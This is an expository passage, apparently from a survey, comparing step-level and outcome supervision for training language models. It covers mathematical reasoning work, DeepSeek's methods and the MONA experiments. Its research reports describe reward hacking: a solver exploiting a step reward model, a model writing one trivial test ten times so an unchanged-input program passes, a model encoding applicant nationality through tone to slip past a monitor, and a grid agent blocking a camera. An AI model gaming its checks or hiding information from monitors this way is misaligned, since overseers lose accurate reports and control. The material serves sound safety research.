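In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the comparison on GSM8k with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version to imitate human worked solutions. Another was given only five, as examples in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, was trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the process. Annotators then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer.

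Some versions also used an *outcome reward model*, which reads a solution and predicts whether its final answer is right.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers, through an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
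| Worked solutions, then a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the model's answer is the most common one among 96 attempts. By that measure, training on final answers did almost as well as training on worked solutions, though it used only one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. With a single solution from greedy decoding, the model trained on final answers did better (36.4% wrong against 41.1%).

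But more of its correct answers relied on faulty reasoning. In one solution with a correct answer, a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The two rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one annotator is enough.

More surprisingly, the last three rows show that the outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors as much as human step labels did, though it learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer itself for comparison. They warn that this may be special to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks a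 bad step can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-known result in favour of step labels came a year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 had written the solutions. They trained a process reward model on the labels and scored each solution by multiplying the reward model's estimated probabilities that the steps were correct. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

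*Let's Verify Step by Step* used a process reward model's scores to choose among solutions, not to train the solver. The solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the one with the highest score was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each, this method chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

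The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. The outcome model had over ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process model's were mostly wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. When the solutions were identical and only the labels differed, step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

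Step labels did better partly because they caught solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check accepts. When the large model also supplied the outcome labels, it could reject these solutions too, and the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the advantage probably comes from knowing where a solution goes wrong. On a hard problem, learning only that a solution is wrong gives little information, but if the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, knowing its position adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

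These results need not conflict with the 2022 results. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. The advantage of step supervision appeared as the number of labels grew.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also says the method has a negative *alignment tax*, meaning that the safer method also performs better, at least in mathematics. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because only the reward model learned from the step labels, and it scored solutions from a solver that had never been trained to raise those scores.

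### Making step labels from final answers

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with a second language model, which finished each partial solution eight times. A *soft* label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. A *hard* label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the method to calculating 3x + 2y one operation at a time, with ten completions from each step. Suppose that x is 12 and y is 7, so the right answer is 50, and that the solver makes a mistake in the second step. The results might look like this:

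| Step | Right answers in ten completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 36 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2y = 15 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3x + 2y = 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One completion noticed that 2y should be 14 and corrected it, so the hard label marks the wrong step as good. The soft label is better here, but it measures how likely this particular model is to recover, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. (If the soft labels are to serve as rewards, the advantage theorem favours the change from one step to the next, here −0.8 for the mistake.)

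The opposite error, labelling a correct step as wrong, is common on hard problems. If the model completes the solution from a correct step only one time in ten, all eight completions fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of 0. At one success in a hundred, this happens 92% of the time. The labels are therefore least reliable on the problems the solver fails most often.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because every step needs its own completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first mistake. In a solution with 16 steps, the program first tests step 8. If any completion from there succeeds, it looks for the mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It keeps halving the range this way, so it needs four tests instead of 16. If a completion repairs an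 earlier mistake, like the one in the table, the program searches the wrong half.

The *Math-Shepherd* experiments also used the labels to train a solver. The table gives accuracy for Mistral-7B, which had already learned from worked solutions.

| Further training | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Process reward model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

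Nobody labelled any steps, so the extra two points came from using the same final answers differently, with much more computation. The comparison omits the simplest alternative, rewarding the solver directly whenever a program finds its answer correct.

### DeepSeek's model trained on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek took that simpler route on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a large base model trained with GRPO. Its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed a required format. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training used about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used. The solutions also grew longer and included more checking and changes of approach, although none of this was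 directly rewarded.

The company had tried process reward models and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- Training against a learned reward model leads to *reward hacking*, in which the solver finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the reward model to stop this takes more computation and complicates the process.

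The paper still says that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions, the ability Lightman and colleagues had measured. It also notes that the failed attempts it reports do not prove that the approach cannot work.

The third reason also led DeepSeek to avoid learned *outcome* reward models when training R1-Zero. When it later trained R1, the version it released for general use, it needed a learned model to judge helpfulness, but used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer training led to reward hacking. The contrast that mattered to DeepSeek was between a program that checks answers and a learned model whose mistakes a solver can exploit.

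### A checker for whole proofs

A program can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one, but many problems require a proof, which can't be checked this way. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones as correct. DeepSeek therefore returned to a learned reward model ten months after R1.

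Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Shao and colleagues then trained a *verifier* to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's, so the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if it invented the faults it listed. They therefore trained a second checker, on expert judgements of the verifier's reports, to decide whether the faults were real and justified the score. Adding the second checker's judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by that checker, without making the scores less accurate.

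The proof writer also had to assess its own work, with 76% of its reward based on the proof's score and 24% on the quality of the self-assessment. A correct proof with a correct self-assessment received a reward of 1. A flawed proof presented as perfect received nothing, while the same proof with an honest account of its faults received up to 0.24.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the second checker to confirm any faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The model used a lot of computation on each problem, and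 human experts graded the proofs.

This method falls between step supervision and outcome supervision. The verifier reads every step, but the proof writer gets one score for the whole proof, so the problem of assigning credit to individual steps remains. The score still reflects the reasoning, because the proof being scored consists of that reasoning. These two papers show how one company's methods changed, but other laboratories may train their strongest mathematical models differently.

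### How a solver exploits a process reward model

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports an example of reward hacking. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to maximise the product of its step scores, with no reward for the right answer, solved 31.2% of the GSM8k problems, compared with 71.1% for a model trained on final answers alone. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it solved 14.2%, compared with 39.8%.

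In another run, on hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The reward model used in training gave the final solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different process reward model gave them 0.03. The solver had learned to produce features that the training reward model scored highly, such as tidy numbered steps and certain recurring phrases.

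A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way lost little accuracy, scoring 92.0% on GSM8k against 92.3%. Exploitation is therefore less inevitable than DeepSeek suggests, though it can be severe.

*Stop Summation* (2025) identifies the main cause as the usual practice of adding up step scores. With a sum, 30 padded steps scoring 0.6 each total 18, while ten excellent steps scoring 0.95 each total only 9.5. Scoring each solution by its worst step ranks the ten-step solution higher. But padding cannot explain the collapse that Agrawal and colleagues saw, because they multiplied step probabilities, and an extra step can never raise a product of probabilities. A reward model that overrates certain wrong steps can be exploited under any of these three rules.

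### Letting the final answer take priority

Agrawal and colleagues propose a method that uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, and final answers alone otherwise. When every answer is wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from. Before training, this was true of the smaller model on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset. The method compares step scores with the average for the same problem, so a trick that raises all of them equally is not rewarded.

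The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes, but one small competition accounts for most of the 20% gain. In percentage points, the average gains across the six tests are about 3.0 and 1.6. Another variant of outcome-only training also beat the method on MATH-500, by 44.4% to 41.6%. The evidence for the restriction itself is stronger, since applying it to the exploited reward brought GSM8k accuracy back up from 31.2% to 71.0%.

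*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) always uses the step scores but limits what a wrong solution can gain from them by subtracting the average score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem. In the paper's example, the task is to find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. One solution assumes without justification that the variables are equal and arrives at 3/4, while the right answer is about 0.81. The argument is otherwise orderly and scores 0.736. The wrong solutions average 0.643, so subtracting that average leaves a bonus of 0.093.

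This approach solved 74.9% of MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training that used twice as many attempts per problem. Adding step scores can evidently work better than using final answers alone. But in both methods, step scores help mainly by ranking failed attempts, and the check on the final answer prevents them from making training worse.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes

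Final-answer labels can also teach a model to check steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) had a model read a solution, write out its reasoning, label each step and predict whether the solution was correct. The reward depended only on that prediction. If careful checking improves the predictions, training should reinforce it.

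They tested this on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 7-billion-parameter checker trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scores 56.5, but it differs in both base model and method. In a fairer comparison, another version of the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 after training on outcomes and 61.7 after training on labels made by finishing solutions many times.

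Writing out the thoughts was essential. Without them, the same training improved the step labels by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much information the thoughts must contain about the step labels:

uncertainty about the outcome before thinking − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

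Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be a yes or a no before thinking (1 bit of uncertainty), the predictions are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. The bound can never exceed one bit because the outcome has only two possible values, but finding the first mistake among ten steps takes about 3.3 bits. The theorem therefore explains why some knowledge of the steps must develop, but the high accuracy is an experimental finding.

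The third term also predicts where the method will struggle. An agent that searches the web or uses software can fail by leaving something out, without taking a clearly wrong step. On such tasks, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Even in mathematics, a weaker model learned a shortcut, and its outcome predictions kept improving while its step labels got worse.

Better checking also barely improved the choice between solutions. The trained checker picked a right answer from eight solutions 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model without the training. Fan and colleagues did not train a solver against their checker, so the checker's resistance to exploitation is unknown.

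In robotics, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turn outcomes into step rewards without finishing any attempt repeatedly. They compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs in past successes and past failures. The step reward is

outcome reward + λ × log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures),

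where λ sets the weight of the second term and a limit keeps the logarithm from becoming too large. A movement that occurs in 60% of successes and 20% of failures gets a bonus of 1.1λ.

If the same action always has the same effect, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the original one. The proof uses the fact that an action that once led to success can do so again. In experiments, fine-tuning a large robot-control model with this reward took roughly half as long as with the outcome reward alone.

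The reward helps only after the first success, because until then every action gets the same penalty. In text, a new solution also soon reaches a point no earlier attempt has visited. Tsao and colleagues use a learned classifier to handle unfamiliar situations in robotics, but the theorem about exact counts does not cover this classifier.

### Worked solutions in the pretraining data

R1-Zero shows that a solver can become very good at competition mathematics without step labels during reinforcement learning. It does not show that a model can do so without ever seeing supervised steps, because base models learn from text that contains many worked solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained their models on about 275 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions before their main experiments. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek's researchers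 acknowledged that R1-Zero's base model may also have learned from the outputs of other companies' models. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that if the right answer is already among the model's top 15 guesses, training can move it to first place.

The numbers fit that explanation. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time, so training has correct answers to reinforce from the start. DeepSeek's earlier experiments with smaller base models (7 and 16 billion parameters) produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

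DeepSeek tried to rule out one source of worked steps by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the models that write long chains of reasoning. The model therefore could not have copied such reasoning from o1 or its successors. After training on final answers, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can develop long reasoning without examples of that style. But Qwen2-Math is a specialised mathematics model, and its training text almost certainly included ordinary worked solutions. That may be why it improved when DeepSeek's earlier model of the same size did not.

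Worked solutions also remained more effective training data than final answers when a stronger model could supply them. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on final answers for over 10,000 updates, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after learning to imitate solutions from R1, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also trained R1 on thousands of example solutions before reinforcement learning, mostly to make its reasoning readable.

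The parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues show how both observations can be true. The models learned a method from a few worked solutions, and the final-answer reward then amplified it. Anyone who looked only at the reinforcement learning would have concluded that the steps needed no supervision. Pretraining on human text may likewise have taught models the methods they use in competition mathematics.

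A direct test would be to pretrain a model on text that includes problems and answers but no working, then reward it for correct answers. Existing theory doesn't settle whether this would work. Abbe and colleagues proved that a transformer trained from scratch on answers alone fails on their graph task, while Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that such a transformer can learn to follow a chain if enough of the examples are easy. Mathematics has many easy problems, so the second result might apply.

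Textbooks and online forums contain centuries of worked mathematics, which developers get almost free. The success of outcome rewards in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they would work for behaviours people have seldom written out. The base model may succeed at those behaviours too rarely for outcome rewards to improve it, in which case someone would have to provide the steps.

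## Rewarding steps by an overseer's approval: the MONA experiments

In mathematics, researchers score steps mainly to get more right answers. Some alignment researchers instead want to supervise steps to prevent reward hacking, which a model can easily learn from outcome rewards. The supervision is meant to remove the incentive for it.

### From "supervise process" to MONA

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. A developer could take either approach with an AI that advises a business, training it on the returns from its past decisions or on whether each decision looks good beforehand to a supervisor who has AI tools to help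 assess it.

They prefer the second approach partly because some outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years. They also expect that a sufficiently capable system would get a high evaluation more easily by tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the job. They concede that training on outcomes will almost always score better on any single metric.

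Ought wanted to build systems from small parts that people understand. MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, requires only that the steps be small enough for an overseer to judge, and the model can reason in any way within a step. Both groups credit the underlying idea to Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014, and to Jonathan Uesato, first author of the 2022 comparison on school mathematics.

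### The two training objectives

Suppose a model takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ at step i of a T-step episode. The table shows the quantity each kind of training is designed to maximise when adjusting that action.

| Training | Quantity to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)] |
| MONA | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

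Here r is the immediate reward, E is an average over the ways the episode might continue, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. To apply MONA, the training program cuts each episode into one-step episodes and updates the model in the usual way. A model trained like this can still prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

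Consider a model that first writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and a computer scores the program by the share of the tests it passes. This final reward is flawed because the model sets its own exam. With γ = 1, the scores might be:

| Tests written first | Approval of the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary total for the first step | MONA total for the first step |
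|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Under ordinary training, writing the easy test loses 0.1 in approval but gains 0.3 on the program, so the model learns to write it. Under MONA, the program's score has no effect on the first step, and the model learns to write varied tests. MONA still trains the second step on the share of tests passed, but varied tests are hard to pass without a working program.

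The overseer only has to prefer the varied tests slightly, and doesn't have to recognise the trick. If both sets of tests scored 0.8, MONA would give the model no incentive to change its behaviour. If the easy tests scored higher, MONA would teach the model to write them. Farquhar and colleagues call this *single-step reward hacking*, an undesired action that scores well by itself, and MONA does nothing to prevent it. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, which requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

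Both methods in the example receive the same approval scores, as in the paper's main experiments, so they differ only in how they treat later rewards.

The paper also proves a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the quantity that training maximises. With ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward. With MONA, it includes only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The model therefore still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a harmful plan could happen to look best at every step, or the model could have learned long-term goals that training did not reward.

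### Easy tests and coded loan summaries

The paper's first experiment used the same two steps as the example, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 649 short Python problems. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what it explored. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

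Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward than MONA on the model's own tests, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. In one problem, the program had to sort a list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Sorting takes only eight more characters of code, but the reward deducted 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sort earned 0.016 more reward even on this easy problem.

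Since the overseer ignored coverage, MONA did not directly reward varied tests either. This is close to the tie in the example, where the model keeps its existing behaviour because the reward doesn't favour a change. MONA models sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, which is a single-step hack. The penalty for long programs, not MONA, discouraged this.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

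The MONA model reached a reward of roughly 0.4, while the ordinarily trained model got close to the maximum of 1. Both models almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties. When the researchers swapped only the applicant's nationality, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and sometimes dwelt on missing information such as credit history.

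In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. Ordinary training still produced the coded summaries, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the model to hide the information. The researchers suggest that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that training therefore led it to pass the information on in code.

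### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, has longer episodes. An agent on a 4×4 grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 point for each move, so it can score almost twice as much by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

To produce the approval scores, the researchers calculated the best strategy that pushes in only one box, then scored each action by how promising the resulting position was under that strategy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the researchers' published data for small neural networks.

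| Training | Pushes in one box, as intended | Blocks the camera and pushes in both |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% |

MONA might have succeeded only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked it. The agent stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour, so the change in incentives was enough to correct an agent that had already learned the trick.

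Ordinary training found the whole camera trick from outcomes, although the trick takes more moves than the intended solution. In the silent lock and hidden parity, by contrast, the learner can't find the behaviour. Cutting off later rewards makes a task harder to learn, and approval has to make up for that. Without any approval, agents that looked only a few steps ahead failed to push in even one box.

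The researchers also tried versions between the two methods, in which each action gets credit for rewards over a limited number of later steps, called the horizon. The camera trick was more common with longer horizons. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. The researchers constructed a small task in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent looking two steps ahead loses 91.

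### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA rules out the automatic step labels used in mathematics, because they are calculated from final answers.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that does depend on outcomes. In the loan task, they had an unchanging copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as approval of the summary. The coded summaries reappeared. A gloomy tone influenced the copy's decisions too, so the model could earn approval by using tone to steer the copy.

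The overseer can instead base its approval on a forecast. It might ask how it would finish the task itself from this point, which is very safe but limits the model to plans the overseer could carry out. It might ask only whether the action looks useful, which allows more plans, since people can often assess a plan they couldn't have devised. It might also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed the coded nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. The paper argues that safety generally falls as approval depends more on outcomes, but it does not test most of that range.

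### What the method gives up

The paper has two theorems about how well a MONA model can perform. If the approval is the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If the approval is instead the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. MONA can therefore do better than a perfect imitation of the expert.

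MONA can also miss much better strategies. If the expert in the earlier two-route problem is the model that finished the attempts, MONA would choose route B, because that model always fails on route A. It would then succeed 60% of the time, although route A followed by the right next step would always succeed. Training on outcomes could find this better strategy if it tried route A often enough.

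Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned the move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Go has a perfect final reward, so there was no flaw to exploit, and using MONA would have lost the move without any benefit.

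The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who analysed the same idea about two years before the MONA paper, thinks the method would sacrifice far more than a few brilliant moves. He accepts that it removes the incentive it targets. But he objects that the model is trained only on how its next step looks, not on whether the project succeeds, so the overseer has to provide all the direction.

Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to treat its steel. This may be the right question, but only someone who knows the design in detail could tell. Byrnes argues that the overseer must be able to pick this proposal out from thousands of similar ones that would not advance the project, not just find it sensible, and that doing so could take nearly as much work as redoing the project. He expects particular trouble with actions taken to gain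 information, because the reasons for them are hard to explain to an outsider. He also doubts that the method would stop a highly capable model from developing long-term goals of its own.

Rohin Shah, one of the team, replied to a similar worry about usefulness in the online discussion of the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues. He argued that if a model is booking a restaurant table, a careless overseer may approve a click on the wrong link, but the overseer sees what has happened so far and can approve going back at the next step. The assistant would then be inefficient but not useless. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. He took no position on how such a model would compare with one trained on outcomes.

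The team also points out that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the model giving approval was no more capable than the one in training. This shows that a model can improve beyond its starting point without a stronger overseer. However, the tasks had only two steps, and an overseer needed almost no background to judge the first. They do not address Byrnes's aeroplane example. The researchers also tried more realistic tasks, but at the time they found it hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

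The MONA paper argues that losing some good strategies is worthwhile for strongly superhuman systems, because their developers could no longer trust the final reward or tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one.

### Learned overseers and later evidence

An overseer that already knows the right strategy has little practical use, so Heath replaced it with a learned one in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the camera trick, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

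That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, and longer training could bring back either the missing ability or the trick. Heath took the 91.5% and 0.0% in the table from the original data, so they are not an independent replication.

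Work on other methods suggests that a learned overseer would be a weak point. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos, adding a judge's scores for each step to the outcome reward. The judge gave high scores to habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on progress. After 30 updates, the step scores were still rising while the outcome reward fell. The model spent so long on these habits that 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before it finished, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Gradually reducing the weight of the judge's scores lessened the problem. MONA would have the same problem if its overseer kept approving further inspections, and it could not use this remedy because it needs the approval throughout.

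*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in text versions of small grid worlds designed to expose unsafe behaviour. The models kept learning to exploit the flawed reward even when the researchers used larger models or assigned credit to individual steps more precisely. The paper did not test MONA either, but its results support the distinction between scoring steps and cutting off later rewards.

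In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the day and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Reward hacking has since become a practical problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reports that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. How much MONA would help depends on how much of this cheating takes several steps to set up.

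## Which safe behaviours need supervised steps

Farquhar and colleagues chose to supervise steps and accepted that a MONA model would miss some good strategies. A stronger claim is that developers have no choice, because outcome rewards cannot teach certain safe behaviours at all. That claim needs four premises:

1. Outcome rewards cannot teach the behaviour within any affordable budget.
2. Better pretraining, worked solutions and easier practice tasks do not change this.
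3. An overseer can judge the model's steps.
4. A model whose steps all pass that judgement has the wanted behaviour.

If the first two premises are true, developers need *step oversight*, which here means labels or approval for the model's own steps. Step oversight will work only if the other two premises are also true. Worked solutions also supervise steps, but they count here as an alternative to step oversight because nobody has to judge what the model does.

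Outcome rewards can fail for several reasons, and step oversight does not help equally with all of them.

### Successes too rare to find

Many safe behaviours consist of not doing something, which makes them unlike the silent lock. A model that leaves other people's passwords alone on 95% of its attempts already produces plenty of good behaviour for training to reinforce. Rare success is more of a problem for safe behaviours that take skill, such as a complete security review of a program. If the review has 30 checks and the model does each one properly half the time, it completes the whole review about once in a billion attempts. If some worked examples raise the rate to 90% per check, it succeeds about once in 24 attempts, which is often enough for outcome rewards to improve it further.

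Step oversight would help here too, but it is seldom the only option, partly because an overseer who can recognise a good next step can also build a worked solution. The overseer samples candidates for each step from the model until one passes, then moves on to the next step. The developer can use the finished solution for ordinary supervised training. Overseeing the model's own attempts is then necessary only if the model cannot learn enough from such solutions, for example because they don't show how to recover from its mistakes.

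### A score that demands every step

Safety requirements often apply to every action in an episode. If each action is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, an episode of 1,000 actions is entirely safe only 37% of the time. For 99% of episodes to be entirely safe, the model can take only about one unsafe action in 100,000.

Ren and Xie proved that learning from outcome rewards alone can take on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of actions in an episode, but in their hard case almost every recorded episode fails. If a model takes 1,000 actions per episode and each is independently safe with probability 0.999, about 37% of episodes are safe, which is enough for training to start. If that probability is 0.99, only about one episode in 23,000 is safe, and a developer would need a better starting model or shorter tasks.

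The opposite difficulty appears later in training. Once 99% of episodes are safe, only one in a hundred contains anything to correct. Step labels identify which of that episode's 1,000 actions was at fault, which a single verdict on the whole episode can't do.

The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that a verifier trained on outcomes needs about n/ln n times as many examples as one trained on step labels, where n is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The same formula gives about 145 times as many for 1,000 steps. This difference may decide which method a developer uses, but it does not make training on outcomes impossible.

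Emadi argues that the cost can be exponential. In this model, each later step blurs the difference that an earlier step made, so that only a fraction η of the signal remains. After k further steps, the signal has shrunk to η^k of its original strength. With n episodes and an initial signal strength of Δ², the final results contain usable information about roughly the last

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps, a distance that Emadi calls the *critical horizon*. For a factory with 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2, it is about 47 stages if η is 0.85 and 72 if η is 0.90. A 50-stage process therefore needs an inspection partway through in the first case but not in the second. Testing more wafers helps very little, since at η = 0.85 twice as many wafers reach back only about four more stages.

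The decay starts over after each inspection, so the factory doesn't have to inspect every stage. But for very long processes, the number of inspections has to grow almost in proportion to the number of stages.

A step whose signal has faded this much also has almost no effect on the final result, so a developer who cares only about the result loses little if the model doesn't learn whether the step was good. That failure to learn matters when the step is harmful in itself, such as a breach of privacy that doesn't change the finished work.

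### Good and bad processes with identical outcomes

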